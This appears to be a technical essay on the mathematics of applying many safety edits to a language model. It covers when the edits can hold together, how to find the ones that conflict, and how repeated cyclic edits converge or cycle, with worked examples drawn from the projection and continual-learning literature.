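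Safety edits are more structured than Cover's random demands, which may raise or lower the number that can hold together. A single direction in the weights may satisfy a thousand edits that make a model refuse similar requests for poison, so a stack of them could go far past the limit. But inputs on related topics may also lie in a small part of the space, which would lower the limit for random demands. Häberle and Bölcskei split structured data into components and prove that the even-odds point is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If the keys for all medical questions lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, the odds of meeting random demands on those questions would be even at 100 edits, despite the layer having thousands of weights per row.

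### Joint solutions out of reach

A developer can also rule out every joint solution by restricting the edits. In the two-key example, when the keys are 10 degrees apart, the shortest joint solution has length 5.8. If the developer allows a total change of at most 5, no joint solution remains, even though the requirements are consistent and there are enough weights.

Restrictions meant to protect old behaviour can also make an edit impossible. If a new key is a linear combination of the keys that AlphaEdit protects, its output can't change either. An edit that needs a different output for that key then can't be made unless the developer protects fewer keys or edits another layer.

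### Why checking pairs is not enough

A stack of edits can pass every pairwise check and still fail as a whole. The simplest example has three edits and two parameters, x and y. Edit A requires y = 0, edit B requires x = 0, and edit C requires x + y = 1. A and B are both satisfied at (0, 0), A and C at (1, 0), and B and C at (0, 1). No point satisfies all three, because A and B require x and y to be zero, so x + y can't equal 1. If edit C could use a third parameter z, making its constraint x + y + z = 1, all three would be satisfied at (0, 0, 1).

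The mathematician Eduard Helly worked out how large a group one has to check. Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), in *Helly's Theorem*, state his result for a finite family of convex sets in d-dimensional space. If every group of d + 1 or fewer sets has a point in common, then all the sets do. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) also gives the contrapositive, that if the whole family has no common point, then some group of d + 1 sets has none either.

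Checking pairs is therefore enough on a line, where d is 1 and the convex sets are intervals. In a plane one has to check triples, and with a thousand parameters one may have to check groups of 1,001. If a model has billions of parameters, a hundred edits are far fewer than d + 1, so the theorem doesn't let the developer test smaller groups instead of the whole stack.

The three-line example extends to any number of edits. With 99 parameters, each of the first 99 edits can set a different parameter to zero, while the hundredth requires all the parameters to add up to one. Any 99 of these edits can hold together. For example, if the developer drops the edit that sets the seventh parameter to zero, that parameter can equal one while the rest stay at zero. The full hundred cannot hold together, but checking every group of 99 would not reveal the conflict.

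Helly's theorem also depends on convexity, which neural networks don't guarantee. Three intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always share a point, but the non-convex sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} overlap in pairs and have no point common to all three. A failed pairwise check is still useful, because if two edits can't hold together, the whole stack can't either. But a long stack needs many of these checks, and passing them all is little evidence that all the edits are compatible.

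### Whether a large model has room for everything

Modern language models have so many parameters that it may seem safe to assume a joint solution exists. Evron and colleagues (2025) call this assumption reasonable for highly overparameterised models, and the counting rule supports it. A hundred edits with a thousand training examples each give 100,000 constraints, far fewer than the number of weights in a model with billions of parameters.

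However, the count covers only the training examples. Suppose one edit trains the model to answer 500 questions about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and another trains it to refuse 500 questions from people planning an overdose. A large enough network can fit all 1,000 examples, as long as no question appears in both sets. The requirements still contradict each other when a person planning an overdose asks about the maximum dose. Adding parameters does not remove this conflict, and it cannot be detected from the model's perfect score on the examples.

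Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, treat the two kinds of requirement as separate problems. Their point repair corrects a network's output on a finite list of inputs. Their polytope repair corrects it on all of the infinitely many inputs in a region with flat sides. For example, it can make an image classifier read a digit correctly at every level of fog between a clear picture and a heavily fogged one. For networks built from piecewise-linear functions, they reduce the region to a finite number of key points. This is practical for regions with one or two dimensions, but the set of all ways to ask for a poison is not such a region.

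*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) also states requirements over whole regions, defining both the removal of one skill and the preservation of another as claims about every input in a region. Its basic definition covers networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than a chatbot. Stating requirements this way makes contradictions easier to see, because two edits that require incompatible outputs can't both hold if their regions overlap.

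Overparameterisation can therefore solve a shortage of parameters, but not the other causes of an empty feasible set. Even with a shortage, it doesn't help if the developer edits only a small adapter, because a model with billions of parameters then has no more room to fit the edits than a small one.

### Finding the edits that conflict

The most direct check is to train on all the edits at once (a joint fit) instead of one after another. If the resulting model meets every constraint, the edits are compatible as far as the training examples define them.

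The meaning of a failed fit depends on the model. If the constraints are linear, a solver can prove that no solution exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur extend this to deeper networks by splitting each network into two channels, one that determines which neurons are active and one that computes the output. If an edit changes only one layer of the output channel, the outputs on a given list of inputs depend linearly on the change, so a linear program can find the smallest repair or prove that none exists in that layer.

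Their worked example is a small network that returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights in one layer, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

The first requirement holds if a is between 0.6 and 1. If the developer may change only a, the second holds only if a is between about −0.67 and −0.53, so no value of a meets both. If b may change too, a = 0.6 and b = 1.2 meet both requirements. The proof that no repair exists therefore rules out only repairs limited to the weights the developer was willing to change.

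Ordinary fine-tuning can't prove that a set of edits is contradictory. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that gradient descent can't rule out a better solution under different training settings. Training on all the edits together may fail because the learning rate was wrong, training stopped too early or the adapter was too small. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, advises that when a solver for nonlinear problems finds no feasible point, the problem's status is "unknown". A developer can gather more evidence by repeating the training from other starting points and with more of the model unfrozen. Success shows that the edits don't contradict each other on the examples used, while repeated failure on the same few edits makes a contradiction more likely but doesn't prove it.

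To locate a conflict, the developer can look for a minimal conflicting subset, a group of edits that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were dropped. In the three-line example, all three edits form this subset. Optimisation researchers call it an irreducible infeasible subsystem, and several solvers can find one automatically. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes the addition of this feature to the solver SCIP, warns that a problem may have many such subsets and that these methods aren't guaranteed to find the one with the fewest members.

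Chinneck describes a simple method called the deletion filter, which drops one constraint at a time and tests whether the rest can hold together. If the rest still conflict, the dropped constraint was not needed for the conflict and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. His example has seven constraints, A to G, and the conflict lies in B, D and F. Dropping A leaves a conflict, so A stays out. Dropping B removes the conflict, so B goes back in. After seven tests, only B, D and F remain. For a stack of a hundred safety edits, this would take a hundred joint fits. To save time, Chinneck suggests dropping constraints in groups and going back to single ones when dropping a group removes the conflict.

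The elastic filter often needs fewer fits. It lets every constraint stretch and minimises the total stretch. It then makes the stretched constraints rigid and solves again, repeating until no solution exists. In the same example, B stretches first, then F, then D, and the fourth attempt fails. The rigid constraints contain at least one conflict, but they may include others that a deletion filter has to remove. A developer could approximate this by training on all the edits together and looking for the ones whose error stays high.

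Both filters rely on correctly determining, at every step, whether the remaining edits can hold together. Suppose the developer drops edit B from the seven, and the other six can hold together but training fails to find a solution. The filter then discards B for good and keeps searching for a conflict among the other six, which have none. For nonlinear problems, Chinneck therefore calls the result a minimal intractable subsystem, a group of constraints that a particular solver with particular settings could not satisfy.

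## Predicting whether and how fast compatible edits settle

Applying a stack of edits repeatedly can take a long time to reach a joint solution, even when one exists. If the constraints are linear and the edits are applied in the same order on every pass, the model always approaches a point that satisfies all of them. How quickly it does so depends on the angles between the constraints and on the order chosen. Neural networks generally have non-convex constraint sets, so repeated passes may never reach a joint solution.

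### The angle between two edits

When two constraints are straight lines, they cross at the joint solution at some angle θ. The first edit puts the model on the first line, at some distance D from the joint solution. The second edit moves it to the nearest point on the second line. The old position, the new position and the joint solution form a right-angled triangle. Its longest side is D, so the side next to θ, which is the new distance, is D cos θ. The third edit moves the model to the nearest point on the first line, which multiplies the distance by cos θ again because the angle is the same.

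The released model may lie on neither line, so the effect of the first edit depends on where the model starts. That edit never increases the distance but may not reduce it, so after k edits the distance is at most (cos θ)^(k−1) times its starting value.

The earlier examples follow this rule. When the lines meet at 45 degrees, each pass of two edits halves the distance, because cos² 45° = 0.5. In the two-key example, cos θ is 0.8, so each pass leaves 0.8² = 0.64 of the distance.

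| Angle | Distance left after each edit | Edits after the first to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 50% | 7 |
| 45° | 71% | 14 |
| 37° | 80% | 21 |
| 10° | 98.5% | 301 |
| 1° | 99.98% | about 30,200 |

For small angles, cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2 (with θ in radians), so halving the angle roughly quadruples the number of edits.

With ROME, a developer can estimate the angle between two constraints from their keys, because each constraint is perpendicular to its key and the two angles are therefore equal. If the rescaled keys have equal length, cos θ is the overlap p that Hu and colleagues computed for pairs of subjects. Most of these overlaps were close to zero, and such pairs nearly settle in one pass. For the two Vladimirs, whose overlap was above 0.95, cutting the distance to 1% would take at least 90 edits after the first, or about 45 passes.

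An edit with many examples imposes many equations, and two such edits meet at several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction constrained by one edit and a direction constrained by the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between such directions that are perpendicular to those already used. An angle of zero means that both edits constrain the same direction, and because the edits are compatible, they require the same value along it. In their 2022 paper on regression, Evron and colleagues show that the smallest non-zero angle, known as the Friedrichs angle, replaces θ in the formula above. They also show that one pass over two edits causes no forgetting, whatever the targets, if and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

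Jeong, Kong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* that when linear constraints have many joint solutions, the passes converge to the one closest to the starting point. The vendor therefore gets the smallest total change to the released model that satisfies every edit.

### Which pairs interfere most

Users notice broken behaviour, which depends on forgetting more directly than on the distance to the joint solution. After n passes over two edits, the vendor has made k = 2n edits and the model is on the second line. Its distance from the first line is its distance from the joint solution multiplied by sin θ. If the model was 1 unit from the joint solution after the first edit, and the keys have length 1, then

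forgetting = ½ (cos² θ)^(k−1) sin² θ.

The factor of ½ comes from averaging the squared error over the two edits, since the error on the second is zero. Evron and colleagues derive this expression as the worst case for two tasks at a given angle.

| Angle | Forgetting after 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.015 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 | almost 0 |
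| 10° | 0.015 | 0.0084 | 0.00003 |
| 3° | 0.0014 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |

After one pass, the pair at 45 degrees has the most forgetting. At 80 degrees, the second edit moves the model almost parallel to the first line, so it causes little forgetting of the first edit. It also brings the model close to the joint solution. At 3 degrees, the lines are so close together near the joint solution that a model on one is almost on the other. At 45 degrees, neither effect prevents much forgetting.

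More passes change the ranking. The pair at 45 degrees halves its remaining distance on every pass, so its errors soon vanish. The pair at 3 degrees starts with a small error but hardly reduces it, and after 100 passes it has the most forgetting of the four. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that forgetting is highest when sin² θ = 1/k. The angle with the most forgetting is therefore 45 degrees after one pass, 13 degrees after ten and 4 degrees after a hundred.

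A model can have low forgetting and still be far from the joint solution. For the pair at 3 degrees, forgetting is 0.0008 after 100 passes, but the model has covered only a quarter of the distance to the joint solution. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting for two tasks falls at least as fast as about 1/(2ek), where e is 2.718, whatever the angle. The distance has no such bound and can shrink arbitrarily slowly if the angle is small enough.

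The results for one pass agree with some experiments. Evron and colleagues cite earlier work that found little forgetting in neural networks when tasks were either very similar or very different.

However, the table compares pairs whose joint solutions are equally far away. This is misleading for edits that require different answers to nearly identical inputs, such as the two painkiller edits, because their joint solution moves further away as the angle shrinks. For those edits, the first edit's error after n passes is (cos² θ)ⁿ, and forgetting is half the square of that error. At 10 degrees, forgetting after one pass is 0.47 instead of 0.015, and it always increases as the angle shrinks. Edits that separate a dangerous request from a legitimate one with similar wording probably behave more like the painkiller pair than like the pairs in the table.

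### A hundred edits in a fixed cycle

For T edits, where T is at least 3, Evron and colleagues prove bounds on the highest forgetting that any compatible set of tasks can produce. They scale the problem so that the joint solution is at most 1 unit from the start and forgetting can never exceed 1. After k single edits, which must amount to more than T full passes,

T²/(24ek) ≤ worst-case forgetting ≤ the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k).

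Here d is the number of parameters and r is the largest number of independent equations that any one task imposes. After n passes, k is nT, so the lower bound equals T/(24en), or about T/(65n). With 100 edits, the bound stays above 0.01 until about pass 153. A vendor with an unlucky stack would therefore have to apply more than 15,000 individual edits to bring forgetting below 1%.

A stack can be this slow with only two parameters. Suppose the constraints are 100 lines through the joint solution. The first 50 turn gradually from 0 to 23 degrees and the other 50 turn back, so each line is less than half a degree from the one before it. Each projection brings the model only slightly closer to the joint solution, because the model is already almost on the next line. But the lines span 23 degrees, so the model still misses many of them noticeably. After 153 passes, forgetting is still about 2%.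 A series of safety edits could resemble this if each one slightly revised the one before.

The upper bounds allow much slower convergence. For 100 edits, T²/√k falls below 0.01 only after a trillion applications of a single edit. The other upper bound depends on the number of parameters, so it is weak for large models. Jeong and colleagues improved on both by proving that worst-case forgetting after n passes is at most a constant times T²/n, regardless of the number of parameters. For large T and n, their estimates give a constant of roughly 0.4, which would guarantee forgetting below 1% after about 400,000 passes. The true worst case for 100 edits therefore lies between 153 and about 400,000 passes.

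Most stacks should settle much faster than the worst case. Jeong and colleagues note that for any particular set of compatible linear tasks, forgetting eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor on every pass. But that factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the worst set of tasks may change with the number of passes, just as the worst angle for two edits changes over time, so bounds that hold for every set shrink only like 1/n.

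The angles between pairs of edits are not enough to predict how fast a longer stack settles. For example, three keys can lie almost in one plane with nearly 120 degrees between each pair. Any two of these edits alone would settle as fast as a pair at about 60 degrees, but all three together can be much slower. If the model differs from the joint solution mainly perpendicular to that plane, every edit is already nearly satisfied, so each projection makes little progress. To detect this, a developer has to examine all the keys together, for example by checking whether their matrix of overlaps is close to singular.

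### Margins and partial edits

Requirements with a margin, such as a refusal score of at least 1, have a stronger guarantee. In their 2023 paper on classification, Evron and colleagues show that a projection never increases the model's distance to the feasible set. They also bound this distance in terms of the distance to the constraint that the model misses by most. A model that nearly meets every margin is therefore near a joint solution, which isn't always true of exact targets.

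The strength of this guarantee depends on a quantity they call the problem complexity, C = ‖w\*‖²R², where w\* is the shortest joint solution and R is the length of the longest input. C is at least 1 and grows as the available margin gets narrower. Starting from zero weights, with three or more edits, the squared distance to the feasible set after k edits is at most

4 exp(−k/(16T²C)) × ‖w\*‖².

The distance shrinks exponentially, but the rate can be very slow. With 100 edits and C = 100, the formula guarantees that the distance falls to 1% of its starting value only after about 960,000 passes. The passes may also settle on a joint solution up to twice as long as the shortest one, whereas with exact linear targets they settle on the nearest one.

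Smaller steps can improve the guarantee. Cai and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods as a Model of Forgetting*, study training that repeats tasks in a cycle and penalises movement away from the previous weights, so that each task is only partly learned before the next begins. Their results cover any smooth convex loss. When a joint solution exists, their bound on the number of passes needed to bring the average loss below a target τ is proportional to

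L × (starting distance)² / τ,

apart from logarithmic factors, where L limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. With squared errors on the scale used above, L is 2, so a target of 1% gives 200 passes times those factors. Unlike the bounds for exact projections, this number hardly depends on how many edits there are. The disadvantage is that the penalty has to be strong, which leaves the newest edit only partly in force. A vendor that needs to stop a harmful behaviour today may not accept that.

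### Curved constraints

These results all require convex constraint sets. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to homogeneous deep networks, whose constraint sets need not be convex. A network is homogeneous of degree r if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by cʳ. For example, a fully connected network with r layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms is homogeneous of degree r, because each layer contributes one factor of c.

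Evron and colleagues showed that training a linear classifier with weak regularisation amounts to projecting its weights onto a margin set, apart from their overall scale. Schliserman and colleagues proved the same for homogeneous networks, except that the set may be curved or split into separate pieces.

In a small example from the paper, the model has two weights and the output [w₁x]₊ + [w₂x]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The edit requires an output of at least 1 for the input x = 2. A model at (−1, −1) can meet this requirement by moving to (0.5, −1) or (−1, 0.5), which are equally close. A tiny difference in the starting point determines which is nearer, so two almost identical models can end up about 2.1 units apart after the same edit.

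With non-convex sets, an edit can move the model further from every joint solution. This can't happen with convex sets, because projecting two models onto the same convex set never moves them further apart, and every edit leaves a joint solution unchanged.

### Two compatible edits that never settle

Schliserman and colleagues construct a model with four parameters and two compatible tasks for which repeated passes fail completely. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

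(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

Each task has one example, and its score must be at least 1. The inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). They differ from these values by tiny offsets, which can be ignored here. The constraints are then

edit 1: (u₁² − v₁²)/9 + (u₂² − v₂²) ≥ 1

edit 2: (u₁² − v₁²)/9 − (u₂² − v₂²) ≥ 1.

Setting u₁ to 4 and everything else to zero satisfies both constraints, since 16/9 is more than 1. Adding the two constraints gives u₁² − v₁² ≥ 9, so u₁ must be at least 3 or at most −3 in any joint solution.

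Suppose all four parameters start at zero. Edit 1 could set u₁ to 3, but it is cheaper to set u₂ to 1, and a projection makes the smallest change that works. This gives edit 2 a score of −1. The cheapest way to correct that is to lower u₂ and raise v₂, which breaks edit 1. The first four edits go as follows, with u₁ and v₁ at zero throughout:

| Edit applied | u₂ | v₂ | Score on edit 1 | Score on edit 2 | Correction size |
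|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.12 | −1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1 | −1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.30 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The same thing happens at every later step. Schliserman and colleagues prove that a correction using u₁ would have a squared length of more than 7.6, while the squared length needed when u₁ stays at zero is never more than about 2. The model therefore stays in the plane where u₁ and v₁ are zero, which contains no joint solution. With the offsets included, the model is always at least 2 from the nearest joint solution and always misses one of the two required scores by at least 1.5.

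The corrections in the table shrink even though neither edit is getting closer to holding permanently. Within the plane, the first edit moves the model to the curve u₂² − v₂² = 1 and the second moves it to the curve u₂² − v₂² = −1. These curves never meet, but the gap between them narrows further from the origin. The weights slowly drift outwards, so the corrections tend towards zero while the broken edit's score stays at −1. A vendor that recorded only the size of each correction would wrongly conclude that the stack was settling.

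A joint fit could have found the solution, since the point nearest the origin that satisfies both constraints has u₁ = 3 and the rest at zero. A stack can therefore pass a compatibility check even if applying its edits one at a time never satisfies them all together.

Schliserman and colleagues show that the failure happens under any order and for a whole region of datasets around this one. Starting from small random weights doesn't always prevent it, because the inputs can be adjusted to put the joint solution much further away than the starting weights reach. But this is a deliberately built model with four parameters, so it doesn't show how often large networks get stuck this way.

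### Starting close to a joint solution

Schliserman and colleagues also prove a positive result for models that start near a joint solution. It applies to homogeneous networks whose output is smooth in the weights. Let Θ\* be a joint solution. The constant G is the most that the output can change per unit of movement in the weights, and β limits how quickly the slope of the output changes. If the model starts within a distance δ of a suitable Θ\*, then after k edits, at the end of any full pass,

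distance to the feasible set ≤ exp(−k r²/(4T²G²‖Θ\*‖²)) × starting distance.

The radius of the starting region is δ = εr/(β‖Θ\*‖), where ε solves

1/(1 − ε)^(T−1) = 1 + r²/(2(T − 1)G²‖Θ\*‖²).

The proof requires that, close to Θ\*, each constraint set is almost convex and any model near every set is also near their intersection. *Quantitative convergence analysis of iterated expansive, set-valued mappings* (Luke, Thao and Tam, 2017) develops a general theory of this kind for cyclic projections and other algorithms. Its guarantees hold in a neighbourhood of the solution, and convexity extends that neighbourhood to the whole space.

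The formula for ε shows how the starting region depends on the number of edits. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−(T − 1) ln(1 − ε) = ln(1 + r²/(2(T − 1)G²‖Θ\*‖²)).

For small numbers, −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε and ln(1 + a) is close to a. Therefore

ε ≈ r²/(2(T − 1)²G²‖Θ\*‖²).

Since δ is proportional to ε, the radius shrinks roughly with the square of the number of edits if nothing else changes. Going from 11 edits to 101 makes it about 100 times smaller. But adding edits can also move the nearest joint solution and change G and β.

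The constants also limit how large the region can be. In a homogeneous network, the score can reach 1 only if the slope of the output at Θ\*, multiplied by ‖Θ\*‖, is at least r. G‖Θ\*‖ is therefore at least r, and with 101 edits ε can't exceed about 0.00005. If r is 2 or more, homogeneity also makes β‖Θ\*‖² at least r(r − 1). δ is therefore at most 0.005% of the length of Θ\*. Within that distance, no example's score can fall more than about 0.0001 below the required 1.

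The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for models that already do almost exactly what all 101 edits require, not for a model that still fails some of them. Repeated passes may well converge from much further away, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

Depth probably slows convergence too. The rate depends on r/G, and Schliserman and colleagues note that r grows by one with each layer, while G typically grows exponentially with depth. They connect this to experiments in which deeper networks forgot more.

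### Whether pretrained models start close enough

Schliserman and colleagues suggest that the local theorem may apply to large pretrained models. These models often have a low loss on a new task before any fine-tuning, and the researchers infer from this that training starts near a joint solution. They don't measure how far any real model starts from such a solution.

This argument has a weakness for safety edits. A vendor makes a safety edit because the model gets something wrong, so the loss on that edit's examples is usually not low. For example, a model that explains how to make a poison has a refusal score well below the required level, so it falls outside the guaranteed region under the calculation above.

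The argument may still be right about distance, if not about loss. A pretrained model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests to some extent, and a small change to its weights may be enough to alter its responses. ProFS, for example, reduces toxic output by filtering out a few directions. If all the edits in a stack need only small changes, the constraint sets could be nearly flat over the distances involved and the linear results would be a fair guide, but no theorem here establishes this for a language model.

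Experiments offer some support for repeating edits. Schliserman and colleagues cite studies in which repeating tasks reduced forgetting in deep networks without any special method to prevent it. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on documents in a fixed, repeating order, and found that loss on a forgotten document began to fall before the model saw that document again. These were ordinary documents, so it is unknown whether refusals recover in the same way.

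According to Luke and colleagues, the constants that set the exact rate in these theorems are hard or impossible to calculate, but an algorithm's observed behaviour can sometimes supply an estimate. For a stack of edits, a developer would test every edit after every pass and record the errors. If the largest error falls by a similar factor each time, the developer can estimate how many more passes the stack needs to reach a given tolerance. If the corrections shrink but the largest error does not, the stack may be stuck like the four-parameter model, and a joint fit from a different starting point is more likely to help than another pass.

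## Handling edits that cannot all hold

When no model satisfies every edit and the constraint sets are convex, applying the edits repeatedly usually brings the model toward a limit cycle, in which each edit makes the same correction on every pass. With two edits, the cycle alternates between the two points where the constraint sets are closest to each other. With three or more, the cycle may not be a good compromise by any measure, so a developer who wants a good compromise has to change the procedure.

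### Two incompatible edits

*Proximity maps for convex sets* (Cheney and Goldstein, 1959) studies a point projected back and forth between two convex sets. As Censor and Zaknoon recount, it proves that a round trip returns a point to its start exactly when no other point in its set is closer to the other set. In a model with finitely many parameters, the repeated projections converge to a closest pair of points, one in each set, if such a pair exists. Each correction moves to the nearest point of the next set, so it can't be longer than the correction before it, and the lengths shrink to the distance between the sets.

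The midpoint of the closest pair minimizes the sum of squared distances to the constraints, making it the least-squares compromise. A vendor with two incompatible edits could therefore find it by averaging the parameters of the two models in the cycle.

Incompatible edits can settle faster than compatible ones. Suppose one edit requires a model's second parameter, y, to be zero, and another requires y to be at least |x| + h. The second set is a wedge whose tip is h units above the line y = 0. If h is 0, the sets touch at the origin, and a model on the line 10 units from the origin is 5 units away after one pass and 2.5 after two, but never reaches it. If h is 1, the distances are 4.5, 1.75, 0.375 and then exactly 0. If h is 4, the model needs only two passes. In *Infeasibility and Error Bound Imply Finite Convergence of Alternating Projections*, Behling, Bello-Cruz and Santos (2020) prove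 that the process always finishes after a finite number of passes when a flat constraint, such as the line, doesn't meet a set with flat sides, such as the wedge. They also find that it takes fewer passes when the sets are further apart.

### Three or more edits

Gubin, Polyak and Raik extended the result to longer lists in 1967. According to Censor and Zaknoon, the 1967 theorem requires every set to be closed (to include its boundary), convex and non-empty, and at least one set to be bounded (to fit inside a ball of finite size). These conditions guarantee a cycle with one point in each set, where projecting each point onto the next set gives the next point. Over repeated passes, the model's position after edit 1 converges to the first point of such a cycle, its position after edit 2 converges to the second, and so on.

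In the earlier example of three lines with no common point, edit A requires y = 0, edit B requires x = 0 and edit C requires x + y = 1. Suppose the model starts at (4, 2). Edit A moves it to (4, 0), edit B to (0, 0) and edit C to (0.5, 0.5). The second pass moves it to (0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and every later pass repeats these three points. Exact linear constraints on finitely many parameters always lead to a cycle, even when the sets they define are unbounded, as these lines are.

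| Model | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After edit A: (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| After edit B: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| After edit C: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Least-squares compromise: (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The compromise minimises x² + y² + (x + y − 1)²/2. Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2x = 2y = 1 − x − y, so x and y are both 0.25. The cycle never goes through this point, and its best position has a sum of squares 50% higher than the compromise. However, the compromise satisfies none of the three edits, while the model satisfies two of them after edit B.

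If every set is unbounded, there may be no cycle. *The Cyclic Douglas-Rachford Method for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Borwein and Tam, 2018) restates a theorem that, for convex sets, either the model approaches a cycle or its parameters grow without limit. For example, suppose one edit requires y = −1 and another requires xy to be at least 1, with x positive. The lower edge of the second set approaches y = 0 as x grows, so the gap between the sets narrows towards 1 but never reaches it. Each pass increases x slightly. If x starts near 1, it reaches about 30 after 10,000 passes. A developer can prevent this growth by adding a limit on the total change to the weights as another constraint, because the models within that limit form a bounded convex set.

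### A stack that looks settled

In 2003 Heinz Bauschke proved what mathematicians had called the zero displacement conjecture. If P stands for one full pass and x for the starting model, then

Pᵏx − Pᵏ⁺¹x → 0 as the number of passes k grows.

The change between the end of one pass and the end of the next therefore shrinks to zero. The sets must be closed, convex and non-empty, but they need not share a point, and none has to be bounded.

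Sipoș (2020), in *Quantitative inconsistent feasibility for averaged mappings*, describes the proof in two steps. Bauschke first showed that some models move as little as we like over a full pass. The second step compares any other model with one of these over repeated passes. A pass never moves two models further apart, so the distance between them eventually almost stops shrinking. Projections are strongly nonexpansive, which means that two models can stay nearly the same distance apart only if they move in nearly the same way. The other model therefore eventually barely moves over a full pass either.

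A vendor who saves a copy of the model only after each full pass could easily miss the conflict. In the three-line example, every copy is at (0.5, 0.5), so the stack looks settled from the first pass. Yet within each later pass, the edits move the model by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71 units, each undoing part of what the others did. Recording the size of each correction within a pass would reveal the conflict.

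The result also covers the model that drifts right without end. After 10,000 passes it moves only about 0.001 units from one pass to the next, but still moves up and down by more than one unit within each pass. Sipoș's version of the theorem includes partial projections, so edits that close only part of their gap can give the same false impression.

The theorem depends on flat geometry. *Cyclic projections in Hadamard spaces* (2021) gives an example of convex sets in a curved space where the change between passes does not shrink to zero. The theorem also does not cover neural networks with non-convex constraint sets, so their saved copies may or may not stop changing.

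Borwein and Tam suggest another algorithm, the Douglas–Rachford method, for detecting that two sets don't meet. Reflecting a point through a set means moving it to the nearest point of the set and then the same distance beyond. The method reflects the current point through the first set, reflects the result through the second, and then moves the current point halfway to the outcome. If the sets are horizontal lines at heights 0 and 1, a point at height h is reflected to −h and then to 2 + h, so the method moves it to h + 1. The point climbs one unit per step forever, whereas it would converge if the sets were convex and met. A longer list of constraints can be rewritten as two sets in a larger space, so a developer could in principle run this test on a spare copy of the model.

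### Why the cycle has no objective

Two-edit cycles minimise the distance between the constraints, so mathematicians looked for a similar quantity that longer cycles minimise. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) proved in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* that there isn't one. In a space with at least two dimensions, no single function Φ(a, b, c) of one point from each set is minimised by the cycles for every list of three convex sets. The same is true of longer lists.

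The proof assumes that Φ exists and derives a contradiction. Suppose the passes go through sets A, B and C in that order, where A contains only the origin and C contains only one point, z. Whatever B is, the cycle then includes the point of B nearest the origin. Φ(0, b, z) must therefore favour points b that are closer to the origin, and Baillon and colleagues show that it must be constant on almost every circle around the origin. Suppose the circle of radius 2 is one of these for both z = 1 and z = −1, where single numbers stand for points on the horizontal axis. (If it isn't, another radius will do.)

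Now let C be the segment from −1 to 1. If B contains only the point 2, the cycle has c = 1, the nearest point of the segment. If B contains only −2, the cycle has c = −1. Therefore

Φ(0, 2, 1) < Φ(0, 2, −1) = Φ(0, −2, −1) < Φ(0, −2, 1) = Φ(0, 2, 1).

The inequalities hold because the cycle minimises Φ, and the equalities hold because 2 and −2 are on the same circle. Together they imply that a number is less than itself, which is impossible, so Φ can't exist.

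For a given stack, one can still write down a function that its cycle minimises, but only if one already knows the cycle. The obvious general candidates, such as total length, fail. The cycle in the three-line example is about 1.71 units long, but going from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and back touches all three lines and is only 1.41 units long.

*Asymptotic behavior of compositions of under-relaxed nonexpansive operators* (Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti, 2013) describes the cycle as a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Each player picks a point in one set and tries to be as close as possible to the previous player's point, but no player tries to reduce the total violation.

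A developer therefore has no general reason to expect that cycling through three or more incompatible edits will produce a sensible compromise. The projections also don't depend on how serious each requirement is. The line y = 0 has the same effect on the cycle whether it represents a requirement about mild rudeness or one about instructions for making a poison.

### Smaller steps

One remedy is to move only a fraction λ of the way to each constraint. Censor, Eggermont and Gordon studied this for systems of linear equations in 1983 and, according to Censor and Zaknoon, proved that as λ approaches zero, the whole cycle shrinks towards a least-squares solution. If there are several such solutions, it approaches the one closest to the starting model.

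In the three-line example, the cycle's position after edit C is (s, s), where s = 1/(2(2 − λ)):

| Step size λ | After edit A | After edit B | After edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (0.33, 0.17) | (0.17, 0.17) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.1 | (0.26, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.24) | (0.26, 0.26) |

Smaller steps take longer. With λ = 0.1, the model may need 44 passes to cover 99% of the distance to its cycle, whereas full steps reach the cycle within the first pass. Instead of fixing λ, a developer can reduce it gradually, for instance to 1/k at the k-th edit. Censor, De Pierro and Zaknoon proved in 2004 that suitable sequences of this kind bring the sum of squared distances to its minimum, as long as the model's parameters stay bounded.

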